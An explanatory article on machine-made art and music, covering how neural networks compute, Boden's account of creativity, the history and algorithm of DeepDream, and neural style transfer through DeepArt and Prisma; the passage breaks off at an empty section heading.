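# Machine-made art and music since DeepDream, and the limits of AI creativity

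## Background: neural networks, generation and the meaning of "creative"

Machine-made art and music are pictures and recordings produced by a computer program, to which a person supplies anything from a complete set of hand-written rules to a single typed sentence. Artists have worked with such programs since the 1960s. In 2015 Google engineers published pictures they had made by running an image-recognition network in reverse. The method became famous as DeepDream, and many people treated the results as art. Over the next decade, developers built programs that repaint a photograph in a painter's style, produce portraits of people who never existed, or turn a typed sentence into a picture or a finished song.

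Almost all of these newer programs are neural networks. Whether they create anything depends partly on what a neural network computes and partly on what "create" means, which people were arguing about well before these programs appeared.

### What a classifier computes

A neural network is a mathematical function that consists of many small parts, called units or artificial neurons. A unit does very little, as Thoma (2016), in *Creativity in Machine Learning*, explains: it takes a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function. In symbols,

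a = φ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

where the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights and φ is the fixed function. A common choice of φ leaves positive sums alone and turns negative sums into zero. The result, a, is the unit's activation. Suppose a unit receives the brightness of two neighbouring pixels, with a weight of +1 on the left one and −1 on the right one. A bright left pixel (0.9) beside a dark right pixel (0.1) gives an activation of 0.8, and two equally bright pixels give 0. That unit is a crude detector of vertical edges.

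Units are arranged in layers. The first layer takes the pixels as its inputs, and each later layer takes the activations of the one before it. In an image classifier, the last layer has one number for each category, such as "beagle" or "teapot", and the network picks the category with the highest number. Thoma counts 750,000 input numbers for a colour image of 500 by 500 pixels, because every pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. Giving every unit a separate weight for each of these numbers would be unmanageable, so most image networks of the 2010s were convolutional, which means that they slide one small set of weights across the whole picture. An edge detector that works in one corner therefore works everywhere in the picture.

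Nobody writes the weights by hand. Engineers start with random ones, feed in photographs that people have already labelled, and measure how far the network's answers are from the labels. They then compute the gradient, a list of numbers giving, for every weight, how fast the error would rise if that weight went up a little. Each weight takes a small step in the opposite direction:

new weight = old weight − step size × gradient

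Repeating this procedure, called gradient descent, over the whole training set reduces the error, much as a walker in fog can reach a valley by always stepping downhill. The same calculus also gives a gradient for the pixels of an image, which shows how changing each pixel would change a unit's activation. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article in the online journal Distill, uses this gradient to change random noise step by step until one chosen unit has a high activation. The network's weights stay fixed while the image changes, as they did in DeepDream two years earlier.

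### From edges to dog heads

InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, is one of the most closely studied classifiers. It was trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) traces how its units combine, and *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* (2020), by the same team, covers the 1,056 units in the network's first five layers.

The first layer holds mostly edge detectors and units that respond to contrast between two colours. By the third layer, some units respond to tiny curves and corners, and about a quarter respond to a single longer line. In the fourth, the weights join short curves into rings, and units for small circles and eyes appear. The fifth has units for boundaries between objects, for fur that parts like hair, and for very small heads. The appendix to *Feature Visualization* shows bookshelves, dog eyes and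 birds in the sixth layer.

Units in still higher layers detect whole objects. A car unit in a middle-to-late layer has weights that favour windows at the top of its patch of the image and wheels at the bottom. A classifier trained on ImageNet has to distinguish about a hundred kinds of dog, so many of InceptionV1's units respond to dogs. Over three layers, the network keeps one pathway for dog heads that face left and a mirrored one for heads that face right, each suppressing the other, and then joins them in units that respond to either.

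There is fairly good evidence that these units, at least the simple ones, do what their names suggest. Olah and colleagues studied the curve detectors by collecting the photographs that activated them most, drawing artificial curves, and rotating images until one unit's activation fell and the activation of the unit for the next orientation rose. They also set weights by hand, following their explanation of the mechanism, and got units that behaved much like the learned ones.

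Some units were harder to explain. One responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and the team concluded that the network was packing unrelated features into the same units to save space. Cammarata has since changed position, and in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) blames ordinary design faults that overloaded the later layers. The original studies found almost no interpretable units in InceptionV1's last layer. With later design improvements, and the same size and training data, 99 to 100% of the units there are easy to interpret. This disagreement is about how tidily a network stores its features, and does not affect the finding that its layers progress from detecting edges to detecting objects.

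The progression from edges to objects is a good rule of thumb for other networks too, though some follow it only partly. Many newer networks are vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches and compute relations between the patches. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports on 6,600 hand-annotated features from three such models, with colours and lines in the early layers and objects in the late ones. In *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations* (2026), the early layers of every model compared placed images with similar edges, colours or textures close together. Two of the models, iGPT and DINOv2, kept much of that sensitivity in their late layers, while the others grouped images by subject.

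### Generators and latent spaces

A classifier labels a picture, while a generator produces one. The standard definition of a generator, given in *Creativity and Machine Learning* (Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2021), assumes that the training images came from an unknown probability distribution, p_data. A generator is a model whose own distribution, p_model, imitates p_data, and every output is a random sample from p_model.

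Nearly every possible list of 750,000 numbers, displayed as an image, looks like coloured static. Only a minute fraction look like photographs of faces, but a generator trained on faces produces one of these almost every time, and a different one with each draw. Generators do this in different ways. A diffusion model, for instance, starts from random noise and removes it in steps.

Franceschelli and Musolesi point out that the goal of a generative model is to resemble its training data as closely as possible, while creativity calls for novelty and diversity. A model that met its goal perfectly would produce new pictures, but they would all look as if they belonged in the training set.

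Many generators work in a latent space, a compressed coordinate system for images or sounds. Each point is a fairly short list of numbers that represents a whole picture or clip, and nearby points represent similar ones. One way to create such a space is to train two networks together, an encoder that compresses each example into a short list of numbers and a decoder that learns to rebuild the example from that list alone.

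Basalla, Schneider and vom Brocke (2020), in *Creativity of Deep Learning*, describe a 2018 system by Bidgoli and Veloso that learned from three-dimensional scans of chairs. The user picks two chairs, and the program decodes a point between their codes into a third. If one chair had the code (2, 8) and the other (6, 4), the halfway point would be (4, 6), which the decoder would turn into a chair with features of both. Averaging two photographs pixel by pixel, by contrast, would only give a double exposure. Real codes are much longer, and a single number in them rarely corresponds to a nameable feature such as the height of the back.

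Some points in a latent space do not decode to anything recognisable. An ordinary autoencoder maps each training example to a single point and is not trained on the gaps between them. The variational autoencoder, a common refinement, spreads each example over a small cloud of points, so a random point usually decodes to something recognisable. Franceschelli and Musolesi note that its images still tend to be blurred, and that some regions decode to outputs nothing like the training data.

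### Boden's account of creativity

Much of the writing on machine creativity uses the account of Margaret Boden, a cognitive scientist at the University of Sussex. In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, Boden counts an idea or a made thing as creative when it is new, surprising and valuable. On this view, creativity is an aspect of ordinary intelligence that everyone has some of. It is also a matter of degree, so it is better to ask how creative an idea is, and in what way, than whether it is creative. "Valuable" is the loosest of the three criteria, since what people find beautiful or interesting changes with time and place. Other writers have proposed further criteria, some of which concern the maker's intentions.

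Boden calls an idea P-creative (for psychological) if it is new to its maker and H-creative (for historical) if it is new to history. Boden's example is a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. The comparison is P-creative because she thought of it herself, but not H-creative, because Shakespeare had already made it. For a generator, the nearest equivalent of "new to the maker" would be "not in the training set". This is a weaker claim than being new to the world, but easier to check for anyone with access to the training set.

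Boden also distinguishes three ways of arriving at a new idea, each with its own sort of surprise.

Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. Collage is the obvious example in visual art, and Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, cites Kurt Schwitters's collages. The result surprises people in the way an unlikely event does.

Exploratory creativity works within an existing style, which Boden calls a conceptual space. A set of mostly unspoken rules determines what counts as a sonnet or an Impressionist painting, and the explorer finds things those rules already allowed. The musical example in *Precis of The creative mind* (Boden, 1994) is Bach's "Forty-Eight", the preludes and fugues he wrote to explore what the system of major and minor keys could do.

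Transformational creativity changes the rules of a style, which allows ideas that were impossible before. A tonal piece, for example, has a home key in which it begins and must end. Composers moved away from that key more and more boldly, until by the late nineteenth century a listener might identify it only from the opening and the close. Schoenberg then proposed dropping the home key and replaced it with new constraints, such as using every note of the chromatic scale.

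Boden admits that the line between exploring and transforming is blurred. Even a slight change to the rules permits something that was impossible before, so someone has to judge whether the change is deep or superficial. Exploration should not be dismissed as second best, since in Boden's view it makes up most of what professional artists and scientists do, including most of Mozart's career.

In 2009 Boden judged combination the hardest of the three kinds of creativity for a computer. A program can pair ideas endlessly, but finding the pairs that have a point takes knowledge about the world that no program then had. That obstacle looks smaller now that generators learn from enormous collections of captioned pictures. A larger training set does not obviously solve the separate problem of choosing which pairs are worth keeping.

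Doubts about machine creativity go back to the 1840s, when Ada Lovelace wrote that Charles Babbage's planned computer, the Analytical Engine, "has no pretensions to originate anything". Two rule-based programs were early tests of that claim, long before DeepDream. The painter Harold Cohen developed AARON from the late 1960s, and galleries around the world, including the Tate, exhibited its line drawings and, later, its coloured pictures. The composer David Cope began Experiments in Musical Intelligence, or Emmy, in 1984. It wrote pieces in the manner of Bach, Chopin and others that many trained listeners admired, but Cope destroyed its database in 2005, partly because so many people dismissed the music for not being human. Boden counted both as exploratory programs. She regarded whether any computer could "really" be creative as a philosophical question without a clear answer, separate from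 what computers can produce.

Cohen supplied AARON's rules, whereas a neural generator learns the equivalent from its training set. Researchers who apply Boden's scheme to neural networks have traced the limit on their creativity to that training set. Basalla and colleagues, whose 2020 review covered 34 papers, treat what a network has learned as its conceptual space, so sampling from it is exploration and blending two chairs is combination. They found the results often high in quality but usually low in novelty, because the training data had already fixed the space. Franceschelli and Musolesi likewise class the variational autoencoder as exploratory, with no guarantee that what it finds will be new, surprising or valuable. The 2020 review predates public websites that generate convincing pictures from text, so its finding on novelty applies to an earlier, weaker generation of systems.

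## 2015: DeepDream and how it makes images

DeepDream came out of research into what image classifiers learn, and its inventor was not trying to make art. In the spring of 2015 Alexander Mordvintsev worked in Google's Zurich office, on a team that kept spam and pornography out of search results. Google let its engineers spend up to a day a week on other projects, and Mordvintsev used his to study the middle layers of neural networks. The historian Arthur I. Miller, in *DeepDream*, describes him waking just after midnight on 18 May and programming an idea that had suddenly come to him. But in *DeepDream Creator Unveils Very First Images After Three Years* (Bailey, 2019), Mordvintsev says he had had the experiment in mind for quite a while. He wanted a network to raise a photograph's resolution by adding realistic detail, but the details he got were "not the ones I expected". One of the early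 pictures that Bailey published is dated 16 May, so Miller may have the night wrong.

According to Miller, Mordvintsev began the first test with a photograph of a cat and a beagle and gave the program only the part with the cat. The program produced an animal with two sets of eyes on its head, another set on its haunches and dog features all over its body. A couple of spiders also appeared in the background. Mordvintsev posted his pictures on an internal Google site, where colleagues in California passed them around. The artist Mario Klingemann told Bailey that a picture of a strange creature leaked onto Reddit before anyone outside Google knew how the company had made it.

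### What the method was for

On 18 June, Google explained the pictures in *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015), which presented the method mainly as a way to check what a classifier has learned. Engineers hope that a network trained on photographs of forks will learn what matters (a handle and two to four tines) and ignore size and colour. One way to check is to start from random noise and change the pixels until the network's score for "fork" is high. When the team did this for dumbbells, every dumbbell had a muscular arm attached. They guessed that the network had never been shown a dumbbell without someone lifting it. A test on similar photographs could easily miss that mistake, since those dumbbells would have arms attached too.

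Changing an image while the weights stay fixed was already an established technique. J. P. Lewis had proposed a version of it as a creative method in 1988. Dumitru Erhan and colleagues used it in 2009 to study individual units, and it later became known as activation maximisation. Wyse (2019), in *Mechanisms of Artistic Creativity in Deep Learning Neural Networks*, compares it to how neuroscientists vary what a subject looks at until a brain cell responds strongly. Researchers at Oxford had made images that maximised a classifier's score for a category. They had also searched for images that matched the activations a photograph produced in a layer.

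These older methods needed a target chosen in advance, such as the category "dumbbell" or a particular photograph. Mordvintsev's variation took the target from the image itself. The user supplies a photograph and picks a layer, and the program strengthens whatever the units in that layer already respond to. If part of a cloud slightly activates the units for birds, the program changes the pixels to activate them more. This makes the cloud look more like a bird, so the units respond more strongly, and after enough rounds a detailed bird appears in the sky.

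The June post ended with the question of whether neural networks could become a tool for artists. On 1 July, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka released the code in *DeepDream* (2015) and asked people to tag their pictures #deepdream. According to Know Your Meme's *Google DeepDream*, more than 10,000 tweets carried the tag in the first six days of July.

### The algorithm, step by step

The code was a short annotated program called *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)*. Caffe is the software library that ran the network. The code uses GoogLeNet, the ImageNet classifier whose layers detect features ranging from edges to dog heads. The program's basic procedure has six steps.

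1. Choose a layer. The default is inception_4c/output, the output of the fifth of the network's nine main blocks.
2. Run the image forward through the network as far as that layer, and record all the activations there.
3. Square the activations, add them up and take half: S = ½(a₁² + a₂² + … + aₙ²). This is the score to increase.
4. Compute the gradient of S with respect to the pixels.
5. Divide the gradient by its own average size, multiply by the step size, and add the result to the image.
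6. Repeat from the second step, ten times by default.

Squaring the activations gives more active units more influence on the pixels, because the derivative of ½a² is a. A unit with an activation of 0.8 has twice the influence of a similar unit at 0.4, and a unit at zero has none. The notebook describes the score as the L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of squares. Its gradient points in the same direction, so the two versions give identical steps after the division in step five.

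That division keeps progress steady, since raw gradients may be tiny for one image and huge for another. The default step size is 1.5 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, so each step changes pixel values by an average of 1.5, and ten steps change them by an average of at most 15. The program also limits values to the displayable range.

A two-pixel example uses the earlier edge detector, with weights of 1 and −1, and brightness from 0 to 1. The patch (0.6, 0.2) gives an activation of 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. The gradient of ½a² is the activation times the weights, (0.4, −0.4), and dividing it by the average size of its entries, 0.4, gives (1, −1). With a step size of 0.1, the left pixel rises to 0.7 and the right one falls to 0.1. The activation is now 0.6, and the faint edge is clearer. Three more steps bring the patch to (1, 0), the sharpest edge two pixels can show.

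The patch (0.2, 0.6) has its edge the other way round. Its weighted sum is −0.4, and the rectifier, which turns negative sums into zero, outputs 0. Making a pixel slightly brighter or darker would still give 0, so the gradient is zero and the patch does not change.

In a whole picture, the division uses one average for all the pixels. Suppose the image consists of the patch (0.6, 0.2) and a fainter edge, (0.5, 0.4), with an activation of 0.1. The gradient's values have sizes 0.4 and 0.1, which average 0.25, so a step of 0.1 moves the first patch's pixels by 0.16 and the fainter edge's by only 0.04. The activations rise from 0.4 to 0.72 and from 0.1 to 0.18, so the gap between them widens.

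Pictures made with the released code show the same behaviour. McCaig, DiPaola and Gabora (2016), in *Deep Convolutional Networks as Models of Generalization and Blending Within Visual Creativity*, ran the code on a selfie and found that a layer with many detectors for circles and arcs drew them where arcs already existed, such as around the eye sockets. But after many repetitions, patterns covered even the blank areas. In a real network, thousands of detectors share every pixel, so at least one is nearly always slightly active and can be amplified. The new patterns also tend to fit together, like plates or petals, because the total score is higher when neighbouring shapes do not interrupt each other.

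### Shifts, sizes and endless zooms

The notebook adds two refinements to this loop. Before each step, the program slides the image by a random distance, up to 32 pixels in each direction. Pixels that slide off one edge reappear at the opposite edge, and the program slides the image back after the step. The network samples an image on a fixed grid, so without the shifts, marks from that grid would build up in the same places.

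The program also works at four image sizes, which the notebook calls octaves, each 1.4 times as large as the one before. For the notebook's sample photograph of a cloudy sky, which is 1,024 pixels wide, the sizes are about 373, 522, 731 and 1,024 pixels wide. Each unit in a layer responds to a patch with a fixed number of pixels. A dog's head 100 pixels wide would span more than a quarter of the smallest version's width but only about a tenth of the largest's, so the small versions produce big creatures and the large ones fill in detail. The tutorial for TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, lists three faults of a version that uses only one size: noise, low resolution, and patterns that all appear at the same scale.

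Enlarging a small picture normally blurs it. To avoid this, the program subtracts the small photograph from the small result, which leaves only the detail it has added. It then enlarges that detail and adds it to a sharp copy of the photograph at the next size. With four sizes and ten steps at each, a default run takes 40 steps.

Making an endless video takes only a few more lines of code. The program runs DeepDream on a picture, saves the result as a frame, enlarges it by about 5% towards the centre and repeats the process on the enlarged image. After 100 frames the view has zoomed in more than 150-fold, and nothing of the starting photograph remains. Starting from random noise works equally well. According to the notebook's comments, some patterns appear far more often than others, as if the process tended to settle on a few of them.

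### Strokes, towers and dogs

The choice of layer determines what appears in the image. Lower layers detect edges, so strengthening them produces strokes and ornament, an effect the notebook compares to an Impressionist painting. Higher layers have units for heads and whole objects, so strengthening them produces animals and buildings. The pictures in the June post had captions such as "Pig-Snail" and "Camel-Bird".

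Most often, however, the animals were dogs, because of the training set. The list of categories that GoogLeNet learned, *1000 synsets for Task 2 (same as in ILSVRC2012)*, has separate entries for the English setter, the Australian terrier, the Scottish deerhound and the Great Dane. Of the 1,000 categories, 118 are breeds of domestic dog, as Miller says, though Mordvintsev told Bailey there were 120. Only five are kinds of domestic cat. The organisers of the ImageNet contest included so many dog breeds to test whether programs could tell very similar things apart. The 2012 contest had a special task for this. *Fine-grained Categorization* (2013), a paper by one of the competing teams, describes the task as often hard for people without expert knowledge. GoogLeNet therefore has many units that respond to dogs, and DeepDream amplifies whatever they detect in a cloud or a face.

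Changing the training set tests this explanation, and several people have done it. McCaig and colleagues ran the same algorithm on a network that had learned from photographs of cars, and got car parts. Google's team used a network from MIT that had learned to recognise places, which filled horizons with towers and pagodas. Klingemann trained one on album covers, which included a "skull" category, and it turned almost any face into a skull. The odd colours also come from the network. McCaig and colleagues point out that GoogLeNet discards much of the information about the colour of whole areas but keeps colour contrast near edges, so the pictures lose their original colours and gain bright contrasting bands.

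Dogs can appear even when the user asks for something else. In the notebook's guided mode, the user supplies a second picture, and the program pushes each part of the image towards the part of the second picture whose activations match it best. McCaig and colleagues gave it a face and a picture of a bee. The output had a bee's yellow colour, fuzz, dark eyes and dangling legs, but also a dog's face.

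DeepDream can therefore draw only with features that the network has already learned, but it can combine them in ways not found in the ImageNet training photographs, such as an animal with eyes on its haunches. The generators that later became dominant are trained to produce images that resemble their training set. DeepDream instead changes an image to produce unusually high activations, so most of its pictures would look out of place among the photographs the network learned from. In Boden's terms, this is combination within a fixed stock of features. The program never changes that stock because the network's weights stay fixed. Only a person can change it, by training or choosing a different network. A person also chooses the photograph, the layer, the number of steps and which results to keep.

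### Artists and the 2016 auction

Some artists tried to get away from the default settings. Klingemann told Bailey that once he understood the program, he looked for ways out of "PuppySlug territory", named after the dog-headed slugs it kept producing. He trained his own networks, and he also got unusual textures by switching off selected activations, which he called neural lobotomy. Gene Kogan zoomed into his pictures repeatedly while alternating between layers. In *Deepdream prototypes* (Kogan, 2015), he describes finding a layer that brought out chalice-like bowls, which rarely appeared otherwise.

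In February 2016 Google and the Gray Area Foundation for the Arts held a show of neural-network art in a former cinema in San Francisco. *Exploring the Intersection of Art and Machine Intelligence* (Tyka, 2016) announced 29 works, with the proceeds of an auction going to the foundation. Works sold for as much as $8,000 (Brueck, 2016). Cade Metz's article on Gray Area's site, *Google's Artificial Brain Is Pumping Out Trippy—And Pricey—Art*, puts the total at roughly $84,000 for the two-day event, while Kelsey Campbell-Dollaghan's article on the same site puts it at almost $98,000 for the auction.

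Visitors could read under each work which of four techniques the artist had used: plain DeepDream, the repeated zoom, pictures made to maximise the score of one category, or style transfer, which repaints a photograph in the manner of a painting. Tyka, a sculptor as well as an engineer, sold four pieces, whose titles came from another neural network. Metz thought some of the works, with their spirals and dogs, looked much alike, but many others were distinct. One buyer, who had spent a few thousand dollars, told Metz it was the first art he had seen that worked "more like a science project". A former Google intern compared it to an advanced version of Photoshop.

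The fashion did not last, as Bailey had expected. He argues that once everyone has the code, an effect becomes so common that it turns into kitsch. Mordvintsev disagreed, telling Bailey that many people had gone into machine learning because of DeepDream, and that the same old network still produced "a beautiful universe of patterns" for anyone more selective about what to amplify. Both may be right, since most people used ready-made apps that gave them few of the choices that Klingemann and Kogan were making.

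### DeepDream for sound

A recording is also a list of numbers, so in principle the method should work on music. Four researchers at Google tried it in *Audio DeepDream* (Ardila, Resnick and colleagues, 2016). They first needed a network that had learned something about music. From records of who had played what, they computed 100 numbers for each track, so that tracks with similar audiences had similar numbers. They then trained a six-layer convolutional network to predict those numbers from 30 seconds of raw sound, or 480,000 inputs at 16,000 samples a second. On recordings held back from training, the predictions accounted for 23% of the variation in those numbers.

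To generate sound, they started from noise or silence and changed the waveform to raise a score, such as the average output of the last layer. The result was "not musical, but it is also not purely noise". They most directly blamed the noisy weights of the first layer, whose units had each learned to respond to a band of frequencies, much as the first layer of an image network learns edges. Every change to the waveform passes back through those weights, so any sound the method generates contains the same noise. The team tried to compensate by penalizing many active units in the first layer at once and abrupt changes from moment to moment.

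They also thought audio lagged behind images on everything that had made DeepDream possible: a demanding task, a network that could solve it, and constraints that kept the output natural. The task may have been the weakest of the three. ImageNet's labels name things visible in the photograph, whereas who listens to a song depends partly on its marketing and the singer's fame, which no network can recover from the sound.

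Later attempts had more success with more modest aims. In *Deep Dream for Sound Synthesis*, Bisig and Wegner (2023) trained small networks to classify one-second recordings of everyday sounds, musical instruments or Mandarin speakers, with 200 or more categories in each set. Starting from white noise, they ran 2,000 steps for each group of units and removed frequencies above 12 kilohertz with a filter, which they found crucial for reducing noise from the deeper layers. They concede that newer generators are clearly better in quality and variety, but they liked that a composer could train such a small network on personal recordings, run it live on stage and learn how each setting changes the sound. The tool makes textures and timbres and leaves melody and structure to the composer.

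### DeepDream as a model of creativity

A few researchers asked whether DeepDream worked anything like a creative mind. McCaig and colleagues compared it with conceptual blending, the theory that people form new concepts by merging existing ones. Most computer models of blending had used ideas that have names, whereas DeepDream merges shapes, textures and arrangements that often have none. The team argued that people may do something similar in their visual imagination before they can put an idea into words.

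They also compared DeepDream with honing theory, which the psychologist Gabora proposed in 2005. According to this theory, a creative idea starts as a vague tangle of overlapping memories and becomes definite as the person considers it in one context after another. In the comparison, the photograph is the problem, the network's weights and the guide picture are memory, and each pass through the program strengthens a faint resemblance. DiPaola, Gabora and McCaig (2018), in *Informing Artificial Intelligence Generative Techniques using Cognitive Theories of Human Creativity*, acknowledge one difference. In honing theory, working on a problem also changes the person's worldview, but DeepDream's weights don't change when it makes a picture. They suggest retraining the network while it makes each image.

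Wyse compares DeepDream to apophenia, the human tendency to find meaningful patterns where there are none. A network trained on dogs turns clouds into dogs because it interprets every image through its limited training data, which is also why biased classifiers make mistakes. Wyse connects this to the way artists see ordinary things personally, but does not claim that the network is creative in the human sense.

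DiPaola and colleagues judged DeepDream by the usual criteria, novelty and value, and found it weak on novelty. Nothing in the program measures how new a picture is. The same photograph and settings give much the same result, and even pictures from different photographs have "a sense of sameness". The researchers rated its value more favourably, suggesting that the score DeepDream maximises could count as a simple measure of beauty, since some neuroscientists think that art works by exaggerating what the visual system already responds to. That is a generous reading, because the score rises as readily for ugly patterns as for attractive ones. Their evidence that the pictures are surprising and pleasing is their own impression, which they did not test on viewers.

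Their proposal for novelty was more practical. The program could compare a picture's activations with those of the training photographs, or of a whole genre of paintings, and favour pictures whose activations were far from all of these. Google's released code did not include this comparison, so a user who wanted something unlike the last picture had to change the photograph, the layer or the network by hand.

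## 2015–2016: Neural style transfer

Style transfer repaints a photograph in the style of a particular painting. Earlier programs either copied small pieces of the painting onto the photograph or followed rules written for a single style. In August 2015, two months after Google's post about DeepDream, three researchers at the University of Tübingen published a method that worked with almost any painting. Like DeepDream, it changes an image's pixels without changing the classifier, but it brings the image closer to both the content of a photograph and the style of a painting.

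Neural style transfer grew out of work on textures. In *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2015), Gatys, Ecker and Bethge used one picture of a texture to generate new pictures with the same look but a different arrangement. They then tried applying the texture of a painting to a photograph. Gatys remembers that he "wasn't really sure if it would work" (quoted on the page for Daily.xyz's online exhibition *Neural Style Transfer*, 2025).

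*A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style* (Gatys, Ecker and Bethge, 2015) combined a photograph of Tübingen's riverfront with each of five paintings, including van Gogh's *The Starry Night*, Munch's *The Scream* and a Picasso nude of 1910. In each result, the houses and the river stay in place, while the colours and brushwork come from the painting.

### Matching the content

The method uses VGG-19, an image classifier from Oxford trained on ImageNet photographs. Each set of weights in a convolutional layer produces a grid of activations, called a channel, with one activation for each position in the picture. One channel might respond to horizontal edges and another to patches of yellow.

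Take one layer with N channels and M positions. Let Pᵢⱼ be the activation of channel i at position j for the photograph, and Fᵢⱼ the same activation for the new image. The content loss is half the sum of the squared differences:

L_content = ½ Σᵢⱼ (Fᵢⱼ − Pᵢⱼ)²

The content loss is zero when every channel has the same activation in the same place in the photograph and the generated image. The choice of layer strongly affects the result. In *Image Style Transfer Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2016) compared two layers. Matching the fourth convolutional layer preserved so much of the photograph's fine detail that the painting's texture seemed merely laid over it. Matching the tenth preserved the objects and their arrangement but let colours and small edges change, so they used that layer.

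### The Gram matrix

For style, the team needed a description of the painting that did not depend on where things were. They took it from their texture work. The Gram matrix of a layer has one entry for each pair of channels, and the entry for channels i and j is

Gᵢⱼ = Σₖ Fᵢₖ Fⱼₖ

The entry is the sum, over all positions k, of the product of the two channels' activations. It is large when both channels are strongly active in the same places.

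Suppose a layer has two channels and only three positions. The first channel, for swirling strokes, has activations (1, 0, 2), and the second, for yellow, has (0, 1, 1). There are three sums to work out:

- swirls with swirls: 1×1 + 0×0 + 2×2 = 5
- swirls with yellow: 1×0 + 0×1 + 2×1 = 2
- yellow with yellow: 0×0 + 1×1 + 1×1 = 2

The Gram matrix is therefore [[5, 2], [2, 2]]. Swapping the first and last positions, like rearranging pieces of the picture, changes the channels to (2, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0). The sums are still 5, 2 and 2 because the order of addition does not matter. The content loss between the two versions is ½(1 + 0 + 1 + 1 + 0 + 1) = 2, so the rearrangement does count as a change of content.

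Swapping those positions only in the yellow channel gives (1, 0, 2) and (1, 1, 0). The middle sum falls from 2 to 1 because the strongest swirl is no longer yellow. The matrix records how much of each feature a painting has and which features occur together, but not where they are.

In a real network the pieces can't move quite as freely. Neighbouring units respond to overlapping patches, and units in higher layers respond to large ones, so a brushstroke survives while the overall composition does not. When Gatys and colleagues ran the texture program on an ordinary photograph, they got a jumble with small areas intact, and matching more layers made the intact areas larger. Some layout also survives at the borders. A yellow box near the bottom left of one source texture reappeared in roughly the same corner, apparently because some channels are active only along the picture's edges.

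The style loss compares the new image's Gram matrix, G, with the painting's, A. For one layer it is

E = (1 / 4N²M²) Σᵢⱼ (Gᵢⱼ − Aᵢⱼ)²

If the painting has the matrix [[5, 2], [2, 2]] and the new image has [[5, 1], [1, 2]], two entries differ by 1. With N = 2 and M = 3, the loss E is 2/144, or about 0.014. The full style loss, L_style, averages E over five layers, from the first convolutional layer to the thirteenth. The low layers control colour and fine grain, and the higher ones larger shapes such as swirls.

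### Weighing one against the other

The quantity to reduce is a weighted sum of the two losses:

L_total = α L_content + β L_style

The program starts from random noise, computes both losses and their gradient with respect to every pixel, changes the pixels to lower the total, and repeats this hundreds of times. Usually no image matches both targets perfectly, so the ratio of α to β decides the compromise. In a series that Gatys and colleagues made from a single pair of pictures, hardly anything of the photograph remains at a ratio of 1 to 10,000, while at 1 to 10 the photograph is clear and the style faint. Their published pictures mostly used ratios around 1 to 1,000. A ratio of 1 to 1,000 does not mean that style counted a thousand times as much, because the content loss is a raw sum over every unit in a layer, while the style loss is divided by the layer's size.

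Different starting noise gives a different picture each time. The team found that starting from the photograph or the painting instead pushes the result only slightly towards that picture's layout. Speed was a bigger practical problem, because an image of about 512 by 512 pixels could take up to an hour to generate on a graphics processor.

### One pass instead of hundreds

The optimisation had to start afresh for every picture. In March 2016 two teams each proposed doing the slow work once, in advance. They trained a second network, called a generator, to turn a photograph into the finished picture in a single pass.

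Johnson, Alahi and Li (2016), in *Perceptual Losses for Real-Time Style Transfer and Super-Resolution*, kept a VGG classifier and the two losses but used them only to train a generator. During training, the generator repaints a photograph, the classifier's activations give the total loss, and the gradient changes the generator's weights instead of the pixels. Training on 80,000 photographs took about four hours. After that, the generator took 0.015 seconds to produce a picture of 256 by 256 pixels, about 1,000 times faster than 500 steps of the older method, which took 15.86 seconds. But the older method needed only 50 to 100 steps to match the generator's total loss, so for equal results the generator was roughly 100 to 200 times faster, which was still enough for video.

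The second team, Ulyanov, Lebedev and colleagues (2016), used *Texture Networks* to generate a texture in about 20 milliseconds, compared with 10 seconds for the older method. Their stylised photographs were as good as the older method's for some paintings and clearly worse for others. They attributed the worse results to the generator working on small areas while the Gram matrix describes the whole picture. *The Starry Night*, for example, has a fixed proportion of stars to dark sky, and a network that repaints one patch at a time cannot easily reproduce that proportion in every photograph. Oddly, the results got worse with too many training photographs, and 16 were enough.

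*Improved Texture Networks* (2017) judged both teams' stylised pictures worse than those of the slow method and largely closed the gap. It also addressed the lack of variety in the generated textures. The original loss rewarded a generator for matching the statistics but not for varying its outputs, so the generator could produce near-copies of a single good texture.

The fast generators were also less flexible than the slow method, which accepted any painting. Each generator learned one style and had to be trained again for another. By 2017 researchers had trained single networks that could produce several styles and blend them.

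### DeepArt and Prisma

Both approaches soon became products. DeepArt, a website that Gatys, Ecker, Bethge and two colleagues opened in October 2015, let people upload any photograph and any picture to supply the style. Each painting took about ten minutes to compute, according to *DeepArt, the computer that paints your portrait*, an article from EPFL, the Swiss university that helped to develop the site. In the spring of 2016, *Monetizing Impatience* (Hennigan, 2016) reported a queue of around 8,000 minutes (five and a half days) for a free picture and 15 minutes for anyone who paid €1.99.

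Prisma, a phone app from a Russian start-up, arrived in June 2016 with a fixed menu of styles. It was based on the idea in the Tübingen paper. By late August people had downloaded it more than 52 million times and processed over 1.2 billion photos, according to CNN's *Wildly popular Prisma app just made a major breakthrough* (2016). Anton Nossik, a Russian internet entrepreneur, told The Moscow Times (2016) that Prisma had beaten DeepArt and others because it was easy to use and fast.

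At first Prisma processed every photo on its own servers, and it needed thousands of graphics processors to handle 35,000 photos a minute. In August its nine developers got half the styles running on the iPhone itself. When CNN tested the app with the phone in airplane mode, a picture took about seven seconds. A phone would need far longer to run hundreds of optimisation steps, so Prisma was almost certainly using one-pass generators. NVIDIA's *The Technology Behind the Viral Prisma Photo App* (2016) fits this, since it describes the company training models first and then running them on users' photos.

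Facebook's *Delivering real time AI in the palm of your hand* (2016) describes a camera effect that repainted the scene as the user filmed it. The company's engineers, Johnson among them, cut the number and width of the generator's layers and shrank the image in the middle of the network. On some phones, each frame took less than a twentieth of a second to process. The engineers judged quality partly by showing people rival versions, because there was no formula for a good stylised picture.

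### Painting style as a statistic

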